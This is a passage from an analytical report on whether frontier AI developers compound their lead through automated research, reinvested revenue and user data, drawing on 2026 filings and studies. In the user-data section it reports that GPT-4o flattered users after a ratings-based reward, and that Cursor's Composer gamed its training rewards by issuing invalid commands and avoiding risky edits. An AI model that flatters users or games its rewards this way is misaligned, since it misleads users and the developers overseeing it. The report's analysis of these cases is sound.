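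The estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the difference other than Anthropic pulling away. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. Progress had also sped up for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April 2026 and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

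A second dispute is over how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Counting this extra compute separately reduces AI's share to less than half. One could still call AI the cause if it was the reason for buying the compute. But the distinction matters to a follower, which might easily rent the same AI but have no way to get the same chips.

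If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress comes from both better software and more training compute, so if training compute grows no faster than before, software must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and compute matter equally in finding those improvements, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because discoveries have been getting harder, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

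Estimates differ widely on how much a gain in researchers' productivity speeds up AI progress. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that making researchers five times as fast would double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling it would take a productivity gain of roughly 40 times, about ten times the gain it was then seeing.

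Cotra also warns that a simple extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. We can't tell from one year of faster progress whether that extrapolation is right, because the pace may have jumped once or may still be rising.

If AI doubles the pace of progress, a follower four months behind lags by as much progress as used to take eight months. This widens the gap, but by far less than in most scenarios of an intelligence explosion.

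### What could hold the loop back

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, whereas Davidson and Houlden expect it to last for at least several tenfold improvements. Because the product of compute and software efficiency has recently grown about tenfold a year, Erdil and Barnett's limit would give a leader about one year of extra progress.

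The disagreement is mostly about whether labour can replace compute. Suppose the two matter equally at first, and AI multiplies research labour by 100 while compute stays fixed. If their elasticity of substitution is 1, as Davidson and Houlden assume, total research input rises tenfold. If it is 0.5, the input doesn't quite double, no matter how much more labour is added.

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the question with data. According to Chan and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu found that limited compute would prevent an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help in that case. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also make the frontier model effectively larger, so useful experiments have to grow by the same proportion.

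Nobody knows whether experiments must grow in this way. Researchers already use very small models to predict how large ones will behave, and better prediction methods could reduce the need for large experiments. Davidson and Houlden also cite interviews in which AI researchers expected their progress to slow by only 40 percent with a tenth of their compute. If that is right, compute matters less than Davidson and Houlden assume, but the researchers were guessing about a situation that few of them had experienced.

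Another obstacle is Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI does 90 percent of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research becomes only ten times faster. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding that Claude spends about 80 percent of the time in its working sessions waiting for human input. Without the waiting, the sessions would finish up to five times as fast.

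The usual reply is that companies will automate the remaining tasks too, and that each step brings a larger gain than the one before. Going from 90 to 95 percent automation raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 20 times. A small difference in automation could put a leader far ahead in speed, at least until the follower automates the same tasks. These growing gains also give companies a strong reason to remove people from the last decisions. It is still unclear which tasks will be hard to automate, and for how long.

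Training runs also take time, currently three months or more for the largest. Davidson and Houlden tested the effect of this by assuming that training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, so some software gains go into shortening runs. This changed the percentages in their results by no more than two points. Developers can also keep improving a finished model instead of training a new one from scratch. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

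### Whether followers get the same speed-up

The worked example assumed that a follower can use only its own models. In practice, it can also rent the leader's released models or download open-weight ones. Its researchers may therefore use tools almost as good as the leader's while its own models are still well behind.

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently become twice as good every three months, so a follower six months behind has software a quarter as good as the leader's. Under their equation, if the follower uses its own models for research and has as much compute as the leader, its software improves about 7 percent more slowly than the leader's. If it can use the leader's best model on the same terms as the leader, its software improves about 41 percent faster, because it has equally good AI researchers and is looking for easier discoveries.

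The leader can prevent this by keeping its best models for internal use. As long as both progress at a similar, steady pace, the equation implies that the follower catches up if the models it can use trail the leader's internal models by less than the follower's lag divided by r. If the follower is six months behind and r is 1.2, the leader would have to hold back each model for five months to stop the gap from shrinking. If r is 3, two months would be enough. Keeping methods secret also helps the leader, since a follower that learns a method doesn't have to rediscover it.

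Renting a competitor's models is also expensive. By August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at outside customers' prices, and those in the top tenth were using over $7,000. At $7,000 a day, a rival would spend about $1.75 million a year on each researcher, while OpenAI pays only the cost of running the models. A model's owner can also stop selling access to competitors. Pistillo and colleagues quote an industry expectation that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself" once models help to build their successors.

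More compute gives the leader an advantage that renting doesn't remove. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, four times as much compute for experiments makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. If the leader can also run four times as many AI researchers, it progresses about 2.3 times as fast, which more than cancels the follower's 41 percent advantage from renting. The gap would then grow until the leader's software was about 28 times as good as the follower's, or some 14 months ahead at the recent pace. At that point, the easier discoveries still open to the follower would balance the leader's extra compute. If the follower had no access to the leader's models and r were above 1, the gap would have no such limit, at least until software approached its ceiling.

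## Compounding through revenue reinvested in computing power

A leader can pay for extra compute with the money its current model brings in. Customers pay more for a better model, and investors pay more for a share in its maker. The company spends the money on chips, data centres and electricity to train the next model and serve more users. The investor Tunguz quotes Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying that a megawatt of computing capacity costs roughly $10 million to $15 million and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one, so it can put the difference into training.

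### Fixed costs and the cost of each use

Developing a model is a fixed cost, the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. Serving the model, which engineers call inference, costs more with every use. If F is the cost of development, c the cost of serving one unit and q the number of units sold, then

average cost = c + F ÷ q

Suppose two companies each spend $5 billion developing a model and $2 serving every million tokens. The larger company sells 5 quadrillion tokens and the smaller one sells 1 quadrillion. Development then costs the larger company $1 per million tokens and the smaller one $5. If both charge $4, the larger makes a profit of $5 billion, enough to develop another model, and the smaller loses $3 billion.

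Size can also lower c. A busy data centre processes many requests together and leaves fewer chips idle, and a company that can commit years ahead gets cheaper compute. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice in the third quarter of 2026. The price was well above that of comparable compute under multi-year contracts, according to the company's stock-market filing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

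A model can pay for itself while its developer loses money. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* repeats an example from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in which a company trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024, but also spends $1 billion on the next model that year. The first model earns twice its cost, yet the company loses $800 million in 2024. Revenue of twice a model's cost can fund a successor that costs twice as much, but if the successor costs ten times as much, investors have to supply the rest.

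### Earnings, losses and commitments in 2026

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so its figures are company statements. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) summarises them. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from press reports about what it told investors. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects these reports. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports every quarter, but the results in *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (Xinhua, 2026) cover search, advertising and cloud computing as well as AI models.

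| July to September 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Long-term commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion (adjusted: about +$2.5 billion) | $895 billion |
| OpenAI | $10.0 billion | adjusted: −$10.9 billion | $750 billion |
| Alphabet, all businesses | $127.6 billion | +$40.6 billion | $1.08 trillion |

The adjusted results leave out some costs, such as the shares Anthropic gives its staff. The commitments are hard to compare because they cover different periods and purposes. Anthropic's are almost all for compute and infrastructure and run for about two decades. OpenAI's are for compute up to 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). Alphabet's extend past 2031 (Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026).

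The Chinese developers that publish accounts are far smaller. In the prospectuses for their January 2026 listings in Hong Kong, Zhipu reported revenue of 312 million yuan (about $43 million) for 2024, and MiniMax reported $53 million for the first nine months of 2025. Each lost more than nine times its revenue. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, can fund them from its large shopping and cloud businesses. In February 2025 it pledged to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Alphabet's capital spending was almost as much, $51.4 billion, in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its chips.

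### How the shares have moved

At the end of 2023, OpenAI's revenue was about $1.6 billion a year, according to press reports, while Anthropic's was about $100 million, according to Amodei. OpenAI was still well ahead in the summer of 2025, but Anthropic passed it within a year.

| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $3.4 billion | 29% |
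| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $5.7 billion | 45% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | 63% |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | 63% |

The approximate figures for OpenAI follow from its reported growth rates. The comparison overstates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. But Anthropic would still have been ahead in the last two quarters with 25% less revenue.

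OpenAI's larger revenue didn't keep it ahead of Anthropic, which suggests that reinvested revenue is not the main thing keeping a leader in front. OpenAI had about 16 times Anthropic's revenue at the end of 2023 and more than twice as much in the summer of 2025, but Anthropic overtook it by selling coding tools to businesses. Once ahead, Anthropic didn't gain further share in the third quarter, because both companies grew by nearly half. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales converted to a yearly rate) was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and that insiders blame the stall on a disappointing new model.

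Revenue therefore responds quickly to the quality of a company's products. A better model soon earns more, which helps the loop start, but this quick response also makes the loop easy to reverse. However, benchmark scores are a poor guide to sales. For example, Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in a quarter that began with OpenAI in first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Shares of compute are harder to track than shares of revenue, because companies disclose little about how many chips they use and often rent them from each other. Capital spending gives a rough idea of the total. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that spending by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, had quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It reached $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI projected $770 billion for the whole year. The United States has a large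 lead over other countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in its sample of AI supercomputers and China had about 15 percent. The sample covered only a minority of the world's capacity.

### What extra compute is worth

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report* that developers are betting that compute will remain important. But a leader needs a lot of compute to lengthen its lead. Effective compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency) is growing about tenfold a year, so a company with twice its rival's training compute and equally good methods is about 3.6 months ahead, and one with ten times as much is a year ahead.

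If the ratio of the leader's compute to a follower's stays constant, so does the follower's lag. Each additional 3.6 months of lag requires that ratio to double again. Extra compute for experiments can lengthen the lag further by speeding up the leader's research.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.7 times OpenAI's. If both companies spent the same fraction of their revenue on training, this advantage would be worth less than three months of lead. But OpenAI had the larger budget. Its adjusted costs for the quarter were about $20.9 billion, 45 percent more than Anthropic's $14.4 billion.

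### A payback example

Suppose a company spends $5 billion on a model that earns $1 billion a month in gross profit, which is revenue minus the cost of serving users. The company needs five months before competitors match it to earn back the $5 billion, which would pay for a successor at the same price. But competitors match the model after four months, when it has earned only $4 billion, and the company has to cut its prices to keep its customers.

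Suppose an AI company earns $2 billion a month in revenue and spends $1 billion of it serving users. A price cut reduces revenue but not the cost of serving users, so a 10% cut would lower gross profit by 20%.

| Price cut after month four | Gross profit per month | Months until sales have earned $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| none | $1.0 billion | 5 |
| 20% | $0.6 billion | 5.7 |
| 40% | $0.2 billion | 9 |
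| 50% | zero | never |

After a 40 percent price cut, the company must borrow, raise money from investors or start its next model four months late. Lower prices may attract more use, but restoring the original profit would take five times as much use and five times as much compute to serve it. A more expensive successor would take longer to fund. If it costs $10 billion, even an unchallenged leader would need ten months of profit.

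*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) makes a similar calculation for GPT-5. It estimates from press reports that OpenAI earned about $6 billion in revenue in the four months when GPT-5 was its main model and spent about $4 billion on inference, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion, or $0.5 billion a month. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed ten months to recover the roughly $5 billion it had spent on research and development in the four months before the release. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably surpassed GPT-5 within about three months.

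The result depends on which research counts as GPT-5's. Some of the $5 billion will have helped later models, and some of the work behind GPT-5 took place earlier. But even half of the $5 billion would exceed the gross profit.

Anthropic's results for 2026 are more favourable. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. By Anthropic's adjusted measure, sales in the second and third quarters covered all of its costs for those quarters, including research on future models.

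### When spending outruns income

That level of spending won't last. Of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments, $70 billion falls due within 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the company's third-quarter rate. To cover it along with staff and other costs, Anthropic must keep increasing sales fast or have investors make up the difference.

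Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors by late October and still held $131 billion. In November it raised another $81.3 billion in the largest share sale on record (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

Here a lead does seem to compound. Anthropic raised that money by selling only about 5 percent of the company, at an opening valuation of about $1.5 trillion. At about the same time OpenAI, now behind in sales, was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target. Expected profits can thus widen a gap in spending long before actual profits do.

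But investors can change their minds faster than a company can cancel its data centres. Tully counts $630 billion of Anthropic's contracts, 70 percent of which it can't cancel even if it has no use for the capacity. OpenAI expects to spend about $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026). If demand fell short of expectations, a leader with large commitments could suffer more than a follower that had waited, and followers might then be able to rent the leader's chips cheaply.

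### Cheap open-weight models

Open-weight models limit what a leader can charge, because other companies can sell access to them without having paid to develop them. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* gives the example of a small Qwen model that matches Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some benchmarks but costs 10 cents per million input tokens, compared with $3 for Claude.

By August 2026 many customers had switched to open-weight models, although a match on selected benchmarks doesn't guarantee that they will. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's fortune. Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI had handled for outside developers at the end of March.

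So far this has cost the leader little. In its filing, Anthropic attributes a loss of about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters to discounts and lower prices on new models, but heavier use outweighed the loss and total revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Some of the pressure to lower prices also came from OpenAI, which cut its prices aggressively.

A shortage of compute may be holding prices up. Two Epoch AI researchers estimate that the world's capacity to serve tokens grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. Open-weight models need chips too, so the shortage limits how far their sellers can undercut the leader. If supply catches up with demand, the leader's margins could shrink quickly.

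### Rivals that don't need to earn

Reinvested revenue gives a leader an advantage only over rivals that depend on revenue from AI. Alphabet can keep developing models however little they earn, because search and related services brought in $63 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly four times Anthropic's total revenue. Even so, Alphabet's heavy investment left its free cash flow, the money remaining after capital spending, at minus $9.1 billion for the quarter.

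Alphabet also profits when Anthropic succeeds. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud, and that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which compete with it. Operating profit at Google's cloud business tripled in a year to $11.1 billion. Hanson argued in 2008 that a winner's gains would reach its suppliers, and in this case one supplier, Google, is also a rival at the frontier.

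Chinese developers show how little revenue a follower needs. Anthropic now earns Zhipu's entire 2024 revenue in about six hours, yet Zhipu makes one of the models that Cloutier and colleagues consider good enough for much of Anthropic's work. Investors and parent companies paid the costs that the Chinese developers' revenue didn't cover. Governments can do the same. In 2024 China set up a fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for its chip industry, although export controls restrict which foreign chips Chinese buyers can get.

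A follower can rely on this kind of support for years, but outside investors eventually want a return, and a parent company can decide that its money is better spent elsewhere. The leader's revenue gives it a source of funds that doesn't depend on continued support from either.

### Natural monopoly or commodity

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra expect the market to become more concentrated. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) they argue that the cost structure favours a few large firms, though they accept that competition among leading developers is fierce. High fixed costs give an advantage to whoever has the most customers. A general model can also do many jobs, so one development budget serves markets that used to need separate products. As training becomes more expensive, fewer companies can afford it. Korinek and Vipra also worry about firms that own several stages of production,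 since a cloud company can favour its own models over its customers' models.

The opposing view is that models will become a commodity, like steel or wheat, which buyers choose mainly by price. If several models do a job equally well, each seller has a reason to undercut the others until the price is close to the cost of serving. The leader then earns nothing extra to reinvest. Dubach applies this to Amodei's example, arguing that if open models catch up within six months, a developer may never earn twice its training costs. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) raises the same concern for the United States as a whole, which has bet on frontier models that could be losing ground to cheaper open ones.

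These views are more compatible than they appear. If the price of using a model falls to the cost of serving it, developers can't recover the cost of development. Companies that depend on selling models would have to stop developing them until few enough remained to charge more. Commodity prices could therefore produce the concentration that Korinek and Vipra expect. Sevilla and colleagues add that profits are often high in markets with few sellers, especially if each specialises, as Anthropic does in coding.

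The outcome depends heavily on whether somebody keeps publishing strong models without needing to profit from them directly. Alibaba can give models away to attract cloud customers, and a government may pay for one to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. While that continues, customers will pay the leader extra only for what the latest open-weight model can't do. A bank that wants to find the flaws in its software before criminals do may pay a great deal more for a model that is four months ahead, while someone drafting emails may pay nothing extra.

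If AI sales stopped covering development costs, Alphabet, Alibaba and developers with state support would be better placed to continue than Anthropic or OpenAI. The current sales leader might lose its place while fewer companies remained at the frontier.

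## Compounding through users and their data

Customers give an AI company information as well as money. When someone corrects a chatbot, deletes the code it wrote or returns an hour later with the same problem, the company can learn what its model got wrong. This information helps the company train a better model, which attracts more users and produces more data. If this loop is strong, the company with the most users improves its models fastest, even if its rivals have equally good researchers and as many chips.

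### What companies collect and may use

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, collects prompts, model answers, code snippets, file names, project structure and user feedback through its coding assistant, Copilot. Since 24 April 2026, it has trained on data from individual customers who don't opt out. It had already trained on data from Microsoft employees and found that users then accepted more of the model's suggestions, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*.

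GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) exclude from training any data from accounts that companies provide to their staff, because GitHub's contracts with those companies bar it. Under terms like these, a developer that grows by selling to large businesses can increase its revenue far more than its training data.

The data also belong to whoever runs the tool, who may not be the model's developer. GitHub can share Copilot data with Microsoft but not with outside model developers. A developer can therefore serve millions of people through another company's product and learn little from them.

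A company that owns a tool still has to keep its customers' secrets. SpaceX bought Cursor, a coding-tool company, in August 2026, and in October The Information published *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*.

### From usage to a better model

The simplest way for a company to use its customers is to test on them, giving a new model to a small random group and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. A huge user base adds little to such a test, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of people tested. Testing on 100 times as many people makes the result only ten times as precise.

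Companies can also train on users' conversations. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta improved the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions. For each version, the team took a varied sample of real conversations and had trained annotators compare alternative replies. It used these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that scores replies, and then trained the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. Seven of the eight publicly released versions increased engagement in week-long tests. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in engagement breadth and 19.4 percent in engagement depth, two measures that Meta calculates from users' behaviour. The share of instructions the characters followed also rose from 59 percent to 85 percent.

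Users' own reactions played a smaller part. Nie and colleagues tried five kinds, including emoji and whether the user kept chatting, but found them noisy even after heavy filtering. They used only two, to help select training examples. Meta therefore got conversations from its users but relied mostly on paid annotators to judge them. A rival with money can hire annotators too, but it needs users, or a good imitation of them, to get the conversations.

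Cursor relies more directly on its users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how it retrains its Composer model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison, the retrained model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are small but could add up if Cursor can keep repeating them.

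### When feedback makes a model worse

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts and urge them into impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly blames a new reward calculated from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably pushed the model towards flattery, while the changes as a whole weakened the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check. Testing on users didn't reveal the problem, because the people who tried the model liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company relied on the users' response instead.

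OpenAI had more users than any rival chatbot company, but this didn't help, because collecting more ratings reduces only random error. If people tend to reward flattery, more ratings won't remove that bias.

Users can also be wrong about whether a model succeeded. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained small models every night on the attempts that simulated users seemed to approve of. In a customer-service test, the customer saw the conversation but not the company's database, and so couldn't tell whether the agent had done what it promised. In that test, 80 percent of the attempts the model learned from were failures for which the customer had thanked it. In a shopping test, one version of the system counted customers who politely gave up as satisfied, and three of its five runs collapsed. Across 97 runs, a higher share of failures among the training examples strongly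 predicted a worse final result (a correlation of −0.81). Models this small probably break more easily than frontier ones, but making a model larger doesn't give it more information about what the customer actually received.

Models also learn to exploit the way a company turns behaviour into rewards. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both habits and changed the rewards. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such cheating easier to catch, since they complain when the work doesn't get done. Complaints can expose broken code but not flattery, because users like being flattered.

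### When data protect a leader

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) analyzes when customer data keep a leader ahead. In the paper, two firms compete on price. Each firm's product has a basic value plus an extra value, f, that grows with N, the number of periods in which the firm has served customers. For an AI company, the basic value is roughly what its model would be worth without user data.

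A firm that expects to learn a lot later can afford to sell below cost now. Each firm's strength therefore depends on the average extra value it would offer if it served everyone from now on, with later periods counting for less:

average = (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δ × f(N+1) + δ² × f(N+2) + …]

Here δ is the weight of each period relative to the one before. The follower wins the market if its basic product is better than the leader's by at least the leader's average minus the follower's.

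Suppose data can add at most $10 to what a customer would pay per period, and δ is 0.9. The leader has already learned everything, while the follower starts from zero and would learn at a steady rate.

| Periods the follower needs to learn everything | How much better its basic product must be |
|---|---|
| 2 | $1.45 |
| 10 | $4.14 |
| 30 | $7.13 |

The leader's data make its product $10 better today in all three cases, but they protect the leader much less if a newcomer can learn quickly. A learning curve that rises steeply and then flattens therefore helps the follower, while the leader needs one that keeps rising after years of heavy use. A follower with a better algorithm may also win with less data, because it learns more from each new customer.

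In the economic model, a firm that wins once keeps winning, because each sale adds to its data while the basic products stay the same. In AI, the basic product changes with each new AI model. If a rival's new model is better by more than the amount in the right-hand column, the leader's data are no longer enough to keep it ahead.

Hagiu and Wright add in *Is knowledge power?* that data protect a firm only if they stay useful. Suppose records lose half their value every six months. A follower that starts with no data but has as many current users as the leader will have at least 75 percent as much useful data after one year and about 94 percent after two, however long the leader has been collecting it. User data in frontier AI seem to lose value at close to this rate. Cursor prefers to train each version of Composer on sessions with that same version, and Meta rebuilt part of its training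 set from recent conversations for every update. If so, a leader's data advantage comes almost entirely from having more users now, rather than from having started earlier.

It also matters whether data improve the product for every user or only for the one who supplied them. Google Maps gets better for everyone when one driver's phone reports a traffic jam, but a smart thermostat that learns when its owner gets up gets better only for that owner. Learning about one user discourages that user from leaving but doesn't help to win new ones. In the model in Hagiu and Wright's *Data-enabled learning*, the winning firm earns less from this kind of learning, because customers know it will make it harder to leave and demand a lower price first. A firm is safest when it has both kinds. Even then, Hagiu and Wright consider the effect usually weaker than in ordinary networks such as telephones, which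 people buy to reach other users.

The best argument for a strong loop in AI comes from rare events. Hagiu and Wright give the example of driver assistance, where a moderate amount of driving might bring 90 percent accuracy but reaching 99.99 percent takes far more. The last few points are also worth the most. AI agents could be similar. A bank won't let an agent move money unsupervised if it makes a serious mistake once in a thousand tasks, and the developer with the most users sees the most mistakes of this kind.

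### Catching up with few users

*Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) argues that data feedback loops entrench the dominant AI companies, and that their power comes increasingly from control over future data, more than from existing datasets. By contrast, *Rethinking Competition Regulation in Generative AI* (2025), a Mercatus Center working paper, argues that developers can buy training data or get it free, and that companies rich in user data face strong competition from smaller ones. Anthropic's experience supports the Mercatus view. It overtook OpenAI in sales, although it presumably started with far less usage to learn from.

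SpaceX's AI unit, which makes the Grok models, had fewer users than OpenAI but made up for this by working with Cursor. Around March 2026, 117 million people a month used Grok's AI features, while ChatGPT had over 900 million users a week, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the model trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which show how programmers and AI agents work together. When Grok 4.5 came out in July, it scored 54 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, handyai's *Model Drop* reports. That was 16 points above the previous Grok and one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but six below Anthropic's Fable 5.

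SpaceX then bought all of Cursor for $60 billion. According to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*, Elon Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors. The price covered Cursor's staff, products and customers as well as its data, so it is a poor measure of what the data are worth. Cursor (2026) stressed that the deal would give it access to SpaceX's chips.

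The results don't suggest that the data were decisive. In November, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* compared the new model with Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Grok led by one point on one software test but trailed 46 percent to 52 on Cursor's own test and 38 to 58 on long command-line tasks. It was far ahead in legal work (20 percent to 7), where records of programming should help least. The comparison shows that buying a leading coding tool was not enough to win at coding. Usage data may still help, since Anthropic has coding customers of its own to learn from.

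To benefit from its users' data, a company also needs a good model to start from. Cursor had plenty of users, but it built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor then trained the model further on code and in a simulated version of its own tool.

Simulations like this are the main substitute for users. If a computer can check the answers, a model can practise without human supervision. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a data flywheel that runs without customers, for a model that operates computers through their screens. The latest version of the model attempts tasks, and the developers filter the attempts and use each one in the stage of training it suits. For Grok 4.5, engineers specified problems and how to verify solutions, and large groups of AI agents then built the practice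 environments. Cursor estimates that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

One reason to make such problems is that models stop learning from tasks they already do well, and most user requests are probably routine. As its models improve, a company may therefore gain more from training on a thousand difficult invented problems than on a million more everyday requests.

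Jackson and colleagues point out that simulated users are less convincing than simulated computers. Real usage is therefore hardest to replace where the simulation has to stand in for a user's judgment. A program can check whether code runs, but not whether an explanation was clear or whether a report was what the customer wanted.

### Other ties to customers

Users may stay with a leader because its assistant stores memories of earlier conversations, their business has connected the model to its own software, employees are used to the tool, or they are under contract, sometimes for a year or more. These ties protect the leader's sales but don't improve its model.

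An assistant's stored memory is an example of the learning about one user that Hagiu and Wright describe. Suppose this knowledge is worth $6 a month to the user, and a rival would need three months to learn as much. While the rival catches up, the user loses an average of $3 a month, or $9 in total. If the rival's model is otherwise worth $3 a month more, the user recovers that $9 in three months. Switching costs a business more because it must also reconnect its software and test that everything still works.

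Some of these ties are to the tool, not the model inside it. Cursor has offered models from several developers, so a programmer could change models and keep the same files and habits. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that when SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build in November 2026, it kept the surrounding software that had made Cursor popular. A developer that owns the tool gets the data and benefits from customers' habits, which may explain why SpaceX wanted to own it.

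AI companies don't regularly publish how many customers they lose to each other, so the evidence on switching is indirect. OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, even as Anthropic overtook it. Anthropic did so mostly by winning about 70 percent of the growth in their combined revenue, rather than by taking OpenAI's existing customers. Their combined revenue a year earlier was only 18 percent of the new total, so even if every customer had stayed and spent the same amount, most of the revenue would still have been open to competition. Customer ties will matter more once the market's growth slows.

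### How the loop compares with research and revenue

User data look like the weakest of the three sources of compounding, at least for general capability. ChatGPT had more than seven times as many users as Grok, yet less than three months after GPT-5.5 was released, Grok 4.5 almost matched it. An equally large advantage in training compute would give a lead of over ten months. The comparison is rough because SpaceX also had many chips and Cursor's data, but a follower with money can get both.

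The substitutes for users also strengthen the other two loops. A developer makes synthetic data with compute and AI agents, so a leader in chips or automated research can produce more of it. Users may still decide who has the best product for a particular kind of work. Jackson and colleagues expect user feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because people will judge finished results instead of single edits.

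The evidence also bears on Sytsma's model, in which β, the strength of learning from use, can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If β were 0.5 for companies, a 16-fold lead in use would make the leader's technology about four times as good as the follower's within a year, before any erosion. OpenAI had roughly that lead over Anthropic in revenue at the end of 2023, but no such gap in technology followed. Countries might retain what they learn better than companies do, since staff and ideas move easily between Californian firms. But China has over a billion potential users, enough to get most of the benefit if the learning curve flattens.

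## Erosion through imitation

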